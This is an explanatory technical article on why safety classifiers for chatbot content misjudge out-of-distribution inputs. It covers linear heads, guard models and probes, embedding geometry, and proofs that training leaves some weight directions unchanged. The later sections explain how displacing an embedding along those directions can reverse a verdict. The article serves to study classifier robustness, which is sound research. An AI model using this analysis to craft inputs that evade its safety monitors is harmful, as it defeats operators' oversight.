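# Why safety classifiers fail away from their training data: embedding geometry and out-of-distribution inputs in harmful-content detection

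## How a safety classifier turns text into a verdict

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or acceptable. Companies that offer chatbots and similar products may use one classifier to check the user's request before the large language model (LLM) processes it, and another to check the LLM's reply before the user sees it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these guardrails, defines the check as a function with two possible outputs, *allow* and *block*. If the output is *block*, the system replaces the LLM's reply with a stock refusal. What counts as harmful depends on the operator's policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists nine categories for Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's family of classifiers, including violence, self-harm, personal data and copyright violation.

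Developers train a safety classifier on labelled examples, and it tends to work well on text that resembles them. It can give wrong verdicts with high confidence on other text because of the steps it uses to turn text into a verdict.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A neural network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and recomputes the vectors layer by layer. In most LLMs, the vector at each position depends on that token and all the tokens before it, so the last vector can carry information about the whole text. That vector, or an average of the vectors at all positions, serves as the text's embedding, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Texts with similar content tend to have nearby embeddings, and ordinary text seems to fill only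 a small part of the space. A small function then reduces the embedding to a single score, which the system compares with a threshold to reach a verdict.

### The linear head

The usual choice for the small function is a weighted sum, which engineers call a linear head, followed by a conversion to a probability:

$$z = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the embedding, $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $x$, and $b$ is the bias, a single number. The dot product multiplies each entry of $x$ by its weight and adds up the products. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the score $z$ to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, so $p$ can represent the probability that the text is harmful. The points with score 0, where $p = 0.5$, form a flat boundary through the embedding space, and the absolute value of a point's score is proportional to its distance from that boundary.

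Some classifiers use an equivalent form with two sets of weights. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a head with 1,024 weights for "safe" and another 1,024 for "unsafe". The head converts the two weighted sums into probabilities that add up to one. Subtracting the safe weights from the unsafe ones gives a single $w$ for the formula above.

Training means choosing the weights so that the probabilities match the labels. Write $y = 1$ for a harmful example and $y = 0$ for an acceptable one. The cross-entropy loss on that example is

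$$L = -\left[\, y \ln p + (1 - y) \ln (1 - p) \,\right]$$

One of the two terms is always zero, because $y$ is either 1 or 0. For a harmful text, the loss is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.01$, so confident mistakes dominate the total. Lenin and colleagues start their head with every weight at zero, so it predicts $p = 0.5$ for every text and the first loss is exactly $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. When they started from the usual small random weights, training collapsed and the model gave the same prediction for every text.

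Suppose the question "How do I kill the weeds in my driveway?" has the embedding $x = (0.8, -0.3, 1.5)$, with only three entries to keep the arithmetic short. If the weights are $w = (1.2, 0.5, 0.9)$ and the bias is $b = -1$, the score is $0.96 - 0.15 + 1.35 - 1 = 1.16$, and $p = \sigma(1.16) = 0.76$. The classifier flags the question at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The question is harmless, so a flag would be a false positive. Lenin and colleagues list similar false positives on "kill the lights" and on "crack" as the name of a pastry.

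Suppose the question appears in the training data with its correct label, $y = 0$. The loss is $-\ln(0.24) = 1.43$. Training changes the weights by a small multiple of $-(p - y)\,x$ and the bias by the same multiple of $-(p - y)$. This is the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With a multiple of 0.1, $w$ becomes $(1.14, 0.52, 0.79)$, $b$ becomes $-1.08$, and the question's $p$ falls to 0.70. Many thousands of such steps over many examples produce the finished head.

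### Four designs

The formula doesn't specify where $x$ comes from or how much of the system can change during training. Four designs are common. The first two are guard models, which are safety classifiers made by fine-tuning (further training) a language model.

To build a guard model with a classification head, developers replace a pretrained LLM's next-word prediction layer with a head like the one above and train everything together, which changes the embeddings as well as the head's weights. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) train their guard models this way in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. So do Lenin and colleagues, whose English model has 0.8 billion parameters and was trained on 584,575 responses. Their head computes a probability at every token while the LLM is generating a reply, and the system stops the reply if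 the probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two in a row. Qwen3Guard-Stream has separate heads for the request, which it scores at the last token, and the reply, which it scores at every token. StreamGuard, the system in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), uses a linear head to compute one risk score per token.

Other guard models generate their verdict as text. Developers keep the word-predicting layer and fine-tune the LLM on examples in which the correct continuation is the label. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard-Gen on more than 1.19 million samples to write "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", along with a category of harm. *ExpGuard* (2026) uses a prompt that lists thirteen kinds of unsafe content and requires one of two words as the answer. Meta's Llama Guard puts its label in the first token it generates, as *TWGuard* (2026) notes. Some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard,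 generate reasoning before the label.

When a guard model writes its verdict as free text, a parser has to extract the label. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guard models and had to handle plain "yes" or "no", tagged scores and labelled lines. Two of the ten sometimes produced harmful content instead of a verdict, which a model with only a classification head cannot do. Writing out a verdict is also slow. Doing so after every token of a reply would multiply the computation by the length of the label, which is why Lenin and colleagues dropped the written verdict of their version 1.0.

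A classifier that writes its verdict as text still uses a linear head. The word-predicting layer of a typical LLM holds one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. If the label is the first token generated, the difference between the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" is the same kind of weighted sum as before, with the embedding at that position multiplied by the difference between the two tokens' weights. When the model writes its reasoning first, the embedding also depends on that reasoning, so the input alone no longer determines the score.

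A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Training adjusts only the probe's parameters, $w$ and $b$, and leaves the language model unchanged. That model is usually the one the probe protects, so the embedding requires no extra compute. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) fit a probe by logistic regression (a linear head with cross-entropy loss) on the last token's activations at a single layer. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this probe has 3,584 weights. Probes have reached production-grade systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and a more compute-intensive classifier examines what the probe flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes usefully complement separate classifiers in detecting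 misuse for cyberattacks.

A probe's performance depends a good deal on how it combines many token vectors into one score. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. A probe on the average of all token vectors did worse than the smallest standalone classifier in the comparison, because averaging dilutes a short dangerous passage in a long harmless prompt. Scoring each token separately, smoothing the scores and taking the maximum fixed most of this problem. That version performed between two standalone classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model. The study did not include direct attacks on the probes.

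The remaining design puts a small classifier on a frozen sentence encoder, a separate network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, called embeddings. Developers compute each example's embedding once, store it, and fit the small classifier to the stored embeddings and their labels. This takes little compute and doesn't require access to the guarded LLM. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) builds on three frozen encoders but, unlike the usual approach, fits its model only to acceptable text. The model's score measures how unusual a text is, so it is an out-of-distribution detector used in place of a harm classifier.

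### Training data and test data

The training distribution is the real or notional source of the training examples, with topics, languages, styles and tasks mixed in certain proportions. Developers normally keep some examples from the same source out of training and test the classifier on them. Performance on this held-out test set shows whether the classifier has learned a pattern or only memorised its training examples. Feng and colleagues trained on 85,164 conversations and held out 2,160 safe and 784 unsafe ones.

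Lenin and colleagues chose their two thresholds on the same six benchmarks they used to report results. To estimate how much this inflated their scores, they chose thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other half. Their F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. However, this check covers only the thresholds. They had also designed part of the training data around the model's errors on those benchmarks, so neither score measures performance on text that had no influence on the model.

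An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source from the training data. It may be a string unlike any ordinary writing, or ordinary writing of a kind missing from the training examples. Being OOD does not make a text harmful. For example, one of the test sets from Feng and colleagues consists of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which are OOD for a classifier whose training data included none.

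### Measuring a classifier

Any threshold balances missing harmful texts against flagging acceptable ones. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it flags. The table shows invented scores for 100 acceptable and 20 harmful texts. The last two columns give the result of flagging every text with that row's score or higher.

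| Score | Acceptable texts | Harmful texts | Acceptable texts flagged | Harmful texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 12 | 1% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 5 | 5% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 15% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

*Recall at 1% false positives* is the share of harmful texts that score above the threshold at which the classifier flags 1% of acceptable texts. Here, that threshold is 0.9 and the recall is 60%. Feng and colleagues use this measure and report 90.8% for a guard model with 9 billion parameters on their held-out unsafe conversations.

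*FPR@95* is the share of acceptable texts that the classifier flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful texts, so lower is better. Here, that threshold is 0.5, and the classifier flags 15% of acceptable texts.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC for the scores in the table is 0.97.

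A classifier with an AUROC of 0.97 can still miss two in five harmful texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Even that rate means 10,000 wrongful flags per million acceptable messages, which is a lot for a busy service. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider plain AUROC unreliable for this reason, so they compute a version that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

AUROC and FPR@95 both require graded scores, which a classifier that outputs only a label does not supply. Suppose the classifier in the table has a built-in threshold of 0.7 and returns only "safe" or "unsafe". It catches 85% of harmful texts and flags 5% of acceptable ones. To compute FPR@95, an evaluator codes "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0 and looks for a threshold that catches 95% of harmful texts. A threshold of 1 catches only 85%, and the only other option, 0, flags every text, so FPR@95 is 100%. AUROC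 also drops, from 0.97 to 0.90, even though the classifier's verdicts have not changed. Any label-only classifier that catches less than 95% of harmful texts will also have an FPR@95 of 100%.

This artefact appears in published tables. Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 100% for the smallest Llama Guard 3 model on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings, when they use the model's labels. When they instead use a graded score, recovered from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe", FPR@95 falls to 82% and AUROC rises from 0.57 to 0.74. On HatEval, a hate-speech benchmark, the same change lowers FPR@95 from 100% to 49%. So part of the bad result on Civil Comments comes from the metric, but the remaining 82% is still very poor and is due to the classifier.

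Even a well-chosen metric measures performance only on the texts used to compute it. A threshold that flags 1% of held-out acceptable texts will flag 1% of acceptable texts in service if the two groups are alike. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, presents such similarity between training data and future data as a fundamental premise of machine learning. For a safety classifier, the similarity must hold between embeddings, because the head computes its score from the embedding alone. Inputs in service must therefore fall in the same regions of the embedding space as the training examples.

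## Where natural text lies in embedding space

An encoder that outputs 1,024 numbers maps each text to a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, and ordinary writing seems to occupy only a thin part of that space. This idea is called the manifold hypothesis. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) describes it as the assumption that data concentrate near a manifold of low curvature, and notes that many AI researchers make this assumption without stating it.

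A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, such as the surface of the Earth. The Earth's surface has an *ambient dimension* of three, the dimension of the space around it. Its *intrinsic dimension* is two, the number of coordinates (latitude and longitude) needed to give a position on it. *Tangent directions*, such as north and east, run along the surface, and the *normal direction*, up or down, leads off it.

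At each point, a manifold of intrinsic dimension $k$ in a $d$-dimensional space has $k$ independent tangent directions and $d - k$ independent normal ones. If ordinary text had an intrinsic dimension of 20 in a 1,024-dimensional space, 1,004 independent directions would lead off the manifold. A small tangent step from the embedding of a lentil soup recipe might reach the embedding of a slightly different recipe, while a step in a normal direction would reach a vector that no ordinary text has. Real embeddings scatter a little around any such surface, so the manifold hypothesis describes a thin region rather than an exact surface.

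### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

TwoNN, a method that Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs only two distances for each point: $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest. In $k$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the $k$-th power of its radius. If points are spread evenly at this scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies within $r_2/t$ of the centre is therefore $t^{-k}$. Writing $\mu = r_2/r_1$ gives

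$$P(\mu > t) = t^{-k} \quad (t \geq 1)$$

It follows that $\ln \mu$ has an average of $1/k$. The estimate from $n$ points, in the form that *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives, is

$$\hat{k} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}$$

Suppose a text's two nearest neighbours are at distances 0.50 and 0.52, so the ratio of the distances is 1.04 and its logarithm is 0.039. If the logarithm averaged 0.039 over all texts, the estimated dimension would be about 25. The median ratio is 1.41 on a flat sheet but only 1.03 in 25 dimensions, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its edge. The method assumes that the density of points is roughly constant out to the second neighbour, as *Less is More* (2025) notes.

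Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimensionality of embeddings of 10,000 English Wikipedia texts. Some of their encoders also take an instruction describing the embedding's purpose. The table gives the estimates for four of these encoders.

| Encoder | Ambient dimension | Clustering instruction | Classification instruction | Search-query instruction |
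|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 | 3,584 | 10.8 | 22.0 | 31.9 |
| E5-mistral | 4,096 | 13.0 | 22.3 | 51.4 |
| SFR-Embedding-2 | 4,096 | 16.3 | 37.0 | 81.4 |
| mE5-large-instruct | 1,024 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 36.6 |

All of the estimates are far below the ambient dimension, but they vary about fivefold for SFR-Embedding-2 on the same texts, so English has no single intrinsic dimension. The estimate depends on the texts, the encoder and the instruction, and for a probe it also depends on the layer. In the six language models covered in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, the intrinsic dimension starts at a moderate value and peaks in the middle layers.

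Tsukagoshi and Sasano also trained logistic regression heads on shortened embeddings. Keeping only the first 8 coordinates of gte-Qwen2 and SFR-Embedding-2 embeddings barely reduced average performance on five classification tasks, including recognising toxic comments. For such tasks, most of the coordinates are redundant on text like the training data.

In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) measured the intrinsic dimension of the cloud of token vectors within a single text. Well-formed texts mostly fell between 5 and 15, with scientific prose around 8 and creative or opinion writing around 10.5. The range is narrow partly because they discarded texts with estimates below 2 or above 18. They infer that a flat space would need about 60 dimensions to hold a cloud with a local dimension of about 10, so the cloud must curve a great deal. Similarly,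 the wire of a coiled spring is one-dimensional, but no straight line or flat sheet contains it.

### The narrow cone

Embeddings also tend to point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, randomly chosen pairs would have an average similarity of 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, computed this average for word vectors in three language models and found it above 0 in almost every layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Vectors like these occupy a narrow cone, and this uneven spread of directions is called anisotropy.

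Anisotropy makes raw similarity scores hard to interpret. If random pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, as in a hypothetical case of Ethayarajh's, two vectors with a similarity of 0.95 are unusually far apart. Anisotropy does not imply a low intrinsic dimension, however, because vectors in a narrow cone can still vary in every dimension, just as the tip of a sharpened pencil is solid in all three.

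Newer encoders still spread embeddings unevenly. Tsukagoshi and Sasano measured this with IsoScore, which is 1 when embeddings vary equally in every direction and close to 0 when a few directions dominate. IsoScore measures spread around the mean, so it does not measure the cone itself. Larger models scored lower, with E5-small at 0.44 and gte-Qwen2 with classification instructions at 0.005. Ganguly and colleagues claim that LLM embeddings spread uniformly and no longer form the cones of earlier models. The two studies tested different encoders, so their results do not conflict directly, but E5-large, from the same family as one of Ganguly's encoders, scored only 0.20 in Tsukagoshi and Sasano's tests.

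### The shell

Ganguly and colleagues, whose safety system scores how unusual a text is, also describe the embeddings of safe text as a hollow sphere. In a poster on the system, they explain this by the Gaussian Annulus Theorem, a result about random points in high dimensions. Suppose each of a point's 1,024 coordinates independently follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The point's squared distance from the mean is then a sum of 1,024 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is close to $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. This distance follows the chi distribution with 1,024 degrees of freedom, which has a standard deviation of about 0.7. As a result, 90% of points lie between 30.8 and 33.2 from the mean, and hardly any lie near the centre.

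Ganguly and colleagues report that the distances from the mean closely follow this distribution for 10,000 embeddings of prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for chatbots. This cannot be true of the embeddings their detector uses, because the detector divides each embedding by its length. Every resulting vector has length 1 and can be at most 2 away from the mean. The researchers must have scaled the plotted embeddings differently, but they do not state how.

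Scaling the embeddings commonly means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which makes the average squared distance from the mean 1,024 for any dataset. A shell radius near 32 is then uninformative, and only the shell's thickness can support the match. The reported $R^2$ above 0.99, on a plot of observed against theoretical quantiles, is weak evidence about thickness. If the $R^2$ comes from a fitted straight line, as it usually does, stretching or shifting the distances leaves it unchanged. A chi distribution with 1,024 degrees of freedom is also so close to a bell curve that most bell-shaped sets of distances would fit about as well.

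Another result from Ganguly and colleagues suggests that safe embeddings spread much further in some directions than in others. They used two distances to separate 10,000 safe embeddings from 2,000 toxic ones. Ordinary distance gave an AUROC of 0.73, while Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how widely the data spread in each direction, gave 0.94. If the safe embeddings spread equally in every direction, the two distances would be proportional and rank the texts in the same order, so their AUROCs would be equal.

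Even a perfect match would leave the intrinsic dimension unknown. On a perfectly round Earth, every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, so distance from the centre cannot distinguish the one-dimensional equator from the two-dimensional surface. Similarly, text embeddings could all lie about 32 from their mean and still form a 20-dimensional manifold that curves within the shell. A thin shell does rule out some flat shapes. In a flat, round Gaussian cloud with 40 dimensions, distances from the centre would vary by about 11% of their average, compared with 2% for 1,024 dimensions.

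Points in the theorem's shell vary in all 1,024 directions, but the manifold hypothesis holds that embeddings of natural text do not. TwoNN can distinguish the two cases. For 10,000 points from a round 1,024-dimensional Gaussian, it estimates a dimension well over 100, which falls short of 1,024 because the points are very sparse in so many dimensions. The values of 11 to 81 in the table come from different texts and encoders, but they are more consistent with a thin region than a full shell.

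### Evidence against a smooth manifold

A thin region is not necessarily smooth. Robinson and colleagues tested for smoothness in token input embeddings, the fixed vectors a language model looks up for tokens before its first layer. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a distance $r$. On a manifold of dimension $k$, this count grows roughly as $r^k$, so its logarithm plotted against $\ln r$ is roughly a straight line with slope $k$. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly as $r$ increased.

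The test rejected smoothness at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 54 of Pythia 6.9B's 50,254, 33 of Llemma 7B's 32,016, and 40 of Mistral 7B's 32,016. That is only about one token in a thousand, but a space with any exceptions is not strictly a manifold. The space may not be smooth around the other tokens either, because the test can reject smoothness but cannot confirm it. In GPT-2, the exceptions were tokens that appear only at the start of words. In Pythia, nearly all were word fragments or other short strings with little meaning on their own.

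Local dimension varies widely between tokens, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. At small distances in Mistral 7B, a quarter of the tokens had an estimated dimension of 9 or less, and another quarter had 220 or more. Earlier work by Robinson and others found isolated tokens, with a local dimension of 0.

There are two reasons for caution about applying this to safety classifiers. A smooth manifold with very sharp bends could produce the same changes of slope, and Robinson and colleagues had to judge from sample plots how far out their test remained valid. The larger problem, which they point out, is that they studied a table of token vectors, not a set of text embeddings. They do prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the table carry through to the output of most possible transformers (the network design behind current LLMs). But for Mistral 7B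 at its full input length, the theorem requires at least 13 or 97 output tokens, depending on the dimension estimate, while a classification head usually takes a single vector.

In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) assume a looser structure for text embeddings, a union of separate manifolds with gaps between them. They base this on earlier studies that found distinct clusters in the vectors language models compute. The manifolds could have different dimensions, which would also fit the uneven estimates for tokens. Nguyen and Luu wanted to train a network to generate realistic embeddings from random numbers. An ordinary generator would also produce vectors in the gaps, because a continuous function maps a connected set of inputs to a connected set of outputs. They therefore added a variable with a fixed number of values, so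 that each value could select a different manifold.

If the region of natural-text embeddings has gaps, a vector between two embeddings in it may lie outside it. For example, the average of the embeddings of a soup recipe and a football report could be far from the embedding of any text. A thin region with gaps, corners and varying dimension is not a mathematical manifold, but "natural-text manifold" is a convenient name for it. A classifier can lack training data away from the region whether or not the region is smooth.

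### A map of the space

For any classifier, the embedding space divides into four parts. The examples in the table assume a classifier trained only on English requests to a chatbot.

| Part of the space | What produces a vector there | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable vectors | No string | None exists |
| Reachable vectors off the natural-text manifold | Only unnatural strings | "lamp of of ninth ;; soup lamp purple the" |
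| Natural text outside the training region | Ordinary writing unlike the training examples | A weather forecast in Swahili |
| The training region, inside natural text | Ordinary writing like the training examples | "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" |

An input in the second part is an *off-manifold input*, and one in the third part is an *unfamiliar natural input*. Both are out-of-distribution, but a detector trained to recognise ordinary writing in general might flag the string of nonsense, while nothing in its training would lead it to flag the forecast, which is ordinary writing.

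Each example probably belongs to the part of the map it illustrates, but it may not, because the map sorts embeddings and an encoder can give a strange string an ordinary one. If an encoder pays little attention to word order, a scrambled question about carpet stains may get nearly the same embedding as the original. Pedashenko and colleagues found that the dimension of a text's token cloud distinguishes some kinds of odd text from ordinary text but not others. Broken output from weaker language models had extreme values, very low for repetitive text and very high for disconnected text. But the dimension changed little when the researchers destroyed a text's meaning and kept its pattern of repetition. Whether a given kind of odd text leaves the manifold therefore has to be measured.

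The borders are also gradual, so researchers have to choose how close a vector must be to a training example to count as covered, and how to separate careless writing from unnatural strings. Each encoder maps text to vectors differently, and fine-tuning a guard model changes its mapping.

### Which vectors a string can produce

People who send text to a classifier choose a string, and the encoder maps it to a vector. Because the vocabulary is finite, there are finitely many strings of a given length. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the size of GPT-2's, allows about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. Cutting a 1,024-dimensional space in two along every axis produces $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$, regions. The vectors for 20-token strings therefore fall in at most about one in $10^{214}$ of these regions, whichever encoder is used.

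This counting argument fails for texts of 66 tokens or more, because there are more possible strings than boxes. For these texts, the encoder limits which embeddings can occur. If it scales every embedding to length 1, no string can produce a vector of any other length. The encoder may also map most strings into a narrow cone, but Ethayarajh's measurements don't establish this for nonsense strings, because the words measured came from ordinary sentences.

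Text is also discrete. The smallest edit adds, removes or replaces one character, which changes at least one token and usually makes the embedding jump. A researcher with access to the vector can move it by any amount in any direction, including exactly along a normal direction, but there may be no string that produces the same movement. Nguyen and Luu cite this discreteness as their reason for modeling embeddings instead of sentences.

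It is hard to show that no text produces a given vector, except in simple cases such as a vector of the wrong length. Finding a string that produces the vector shows that it is reachable, but a failed search proves little, because even the 20-token strings are far too numerous to check. So when a classifier head misclassifies a vector that a researcher has altered directly, we may not know whether any message could trigger the same error.

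## Why training leaves the verdict undetermined away from the data

A linear head gives a score to every vector in embedding space, even those far from every training example. The score depends on the training examples and on the weights' initial values. In directions where the training embeddings do not vary, the initial values can determine the verdict.

### Weights that training never changes

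Write $x_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th training example, $y_i$ for its label and $p_i$ for the probability that the head currently gives it. The gradient of the total cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

Each $p_i - y_i$ is a single number, so each example contributes a multiple of its own embedding. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this sum at every step. After any number of steps, the weights are

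$$w_{\text{end}} = w_{\text{start}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i x_i$$

for some numbers $c_i$. Now take a direction $u$ that is perpendicular to every training embedding, so $u \cdot x_i = 0$ for all $i$. The sum then contributes nothing in that direction, and $u \cdot w_{\text{end}} = u \cdot w_{\text{start}}$. Longer training does not change this weight, and neither do more examples of the same kind.

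The training embeddings may instead all share the same nonzero value in some direction. If that value is 2, the weight in that direction adds twice itself to every training score, so it acts as a second bias. Training can then determine only the sum of the bias and twice the weight, and infinitely many pairs of bias and weight give the same sum.

Suppose embeddings have three entries and all the training examples lie in the plane $x_3 = 0$. Training ends with the weights $(3, 0, -0.8)$ and a bias of 0, where $-0.8$ is the third weight's random starting value. A harmful text at $(1, 0, 0)$ scores 3, which gives a probability of 0.95. The vector $(1, 0, 5)$ has the same first two coordinates, the only ones that carried information in training, but it scores $3 - 4 = -1$. Its probability is 0.27, so the head accepts it at a threshold of 0.5. The table shows how the result depends on the third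 weight's starting value.

| Starting value of the third weight | Score at (1, 0, 0) | Score at (1, 0, 5) | Probability at (1, 0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 7 | 0.999 |

The three heads agree on every training example and on every held-out example in the same plane, so they would score the same on an ordinary test set. An off-manifold input could have a nonzero third coordinate, and so could an unfamiliar natural input, such as a Swahili sentence given to a head trained only on English.

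The derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so its steps can have a component in an unused direction. The weight in that direction may then drift, and training on the labels does not correct the drift because it does not affect any training score.

### How small weights add up

A displacement of 5 is long for data that lie about 1 from the boundary, but with many unused directions, a much shorter one is enough to cancel the score. Suppose a head has 1,000 unused directions, and its starting weights in them are random with a standard deviation of 0.1. These weights form a vector of length about $0.1 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 3.16$. Moving an embedding directly against this vector lowers the score by 3.16 per unit of distance, so a displacement of $3 / 3.16 \approx 0.95$ cancels a score of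 3. Each of the 1,000 coordinates changes by about 0.03.

The boundary is a distance of 1 away along the informative first coordinate, which has a weight of 3. It is slightly closer along the unused directions combined, although each of their weights is only about a thirtieth as large.

The effect of a displacement on the score depends heavily on its direction. A random displacement of length 0.95 within the 1,000 directions typically changes the score by about 0.1, because most of its small contributions cancel out. A random displacement would need a length of about 30 to change the score by 3. A strange input therefore does not necessarily receive a wrong verdict. An input that is strange by accident may keep nearly the same score at a distance where a displacement chosen for its effect would reverse the verdict, if some string can produce that displacement.

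The standard deviation of 0.1 is also fairly high. A common scheme uses $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.031 for a 1,024-dimensional embedding. With that scheme, the 1,000 leftover weights have a combined length of about 1, and cancelling a score of 3 takes a displacement of about 3. Lenin and colleagues start every weight in their head at zero, so they would have no leftover weights in these directions.

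### A network with a hidden layer

Some classifiers place another layer of weights between the embedding and the score. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that leftover weights can survive there too. They analysed the network

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x)$$

Each of the $m$ terms in $N(x)$ is a hidden neuron with its own weight vector $w_i$. The ReLU function, $\max(0, \cdot)$, makes the neuron inactive when $w_i \cdot x$ is negative. The sign of $N(x)$ is the verdict.

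The proof assumes that the training data lie in a linear subspace that leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions unused. It places no condition on the number of examples or their arrangement within the subspace. The network has no biases, and training changes only the first layer. The output weights $a_i$ stay at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$, and the entries of each $w_i$ start as random numbers with variance $1/d$. Each example's gradient for $w_i$ is again a multiple of the example, so the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its starting value.

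The first theorem concerns sensitivity. At a point in the subspace where $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active, the gradient of $N$ in the unused directions has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random start. For 20-dimensional data in a 1,024-dimensional space, with half the neurons active, this length is about 0.5, and the probability is practically 1.

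A large gradient at a point does not guarantee that the verdict changes nearby, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. The second theorem supplies the guarantee. With high probability, some displacement $v$ in the unused directions reverses the verdict at a point $x$, and its length is at most

$$\|v\| \le 8\sqrt{2}\; |N(x)| \; \frac{m}{k'} \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

Here $k'$ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current verdict. The displacement lies along the same line for every point in the subspace. Moving one way along that line turns positive verdicts negative, and moving the other way turns negative verdicts positive.

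This theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2 d)$, which is very restrictive at practical sizes. With 1,004 unused dimensions out of 1,024, this condition allows at most four hidden neurons. If one of the four is active and opposes the verdict, the bound on the displacement for a score of 3 is about 137, while an embedding with entries of around 1 has a length of 32. The bound becomes small relative to the embedding's length only in much larger spaces, because the length of such embeddings grows as $\sqrt{d}$ and the bound need not grow with $d$.

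Melamed and colleagues regard the condition on $\ell$ as a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments support this view. They trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits compressed to 32 dimensions and on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere. They measured how far 200 points had to move before the verdict changed. Starting with smaller first-layer weights increased that distance in the unused directions and hardly affected it within the data subspace, as leftover weights would.

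### Smaller starting weights and a weight penalty

The paper analyses two remedies, one of which is to start training with smaller weights. If their initial standard deviation is $1/(d\sqrt{2})$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d}$, the gradient in the unused directions is at most $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the 1,024-dimensional example, the gradient falls from at least 0.5 to at most 0.03.

The other remedy is a weight penalty, also called L2 regularisation. Developers add $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The gradient of this term is $\lambda w$, so a training step of size $\eta$ multiplies each unused weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$. After $T$ steps,

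$$w_u^{\text{end}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T\, w_u^{\text{start}}$$

The shrinkage can be very slow. Fine-tuning runs often use a step size $\eta$ near 0.00001 and a penalty $\lambda$ near 0.01, so each step shrinks a leftover weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of about one ten-millionth. Ten thousand steps remove only 0.1% of the weight. Matching the effect of the smaller starting weights would take about 38 million steps.

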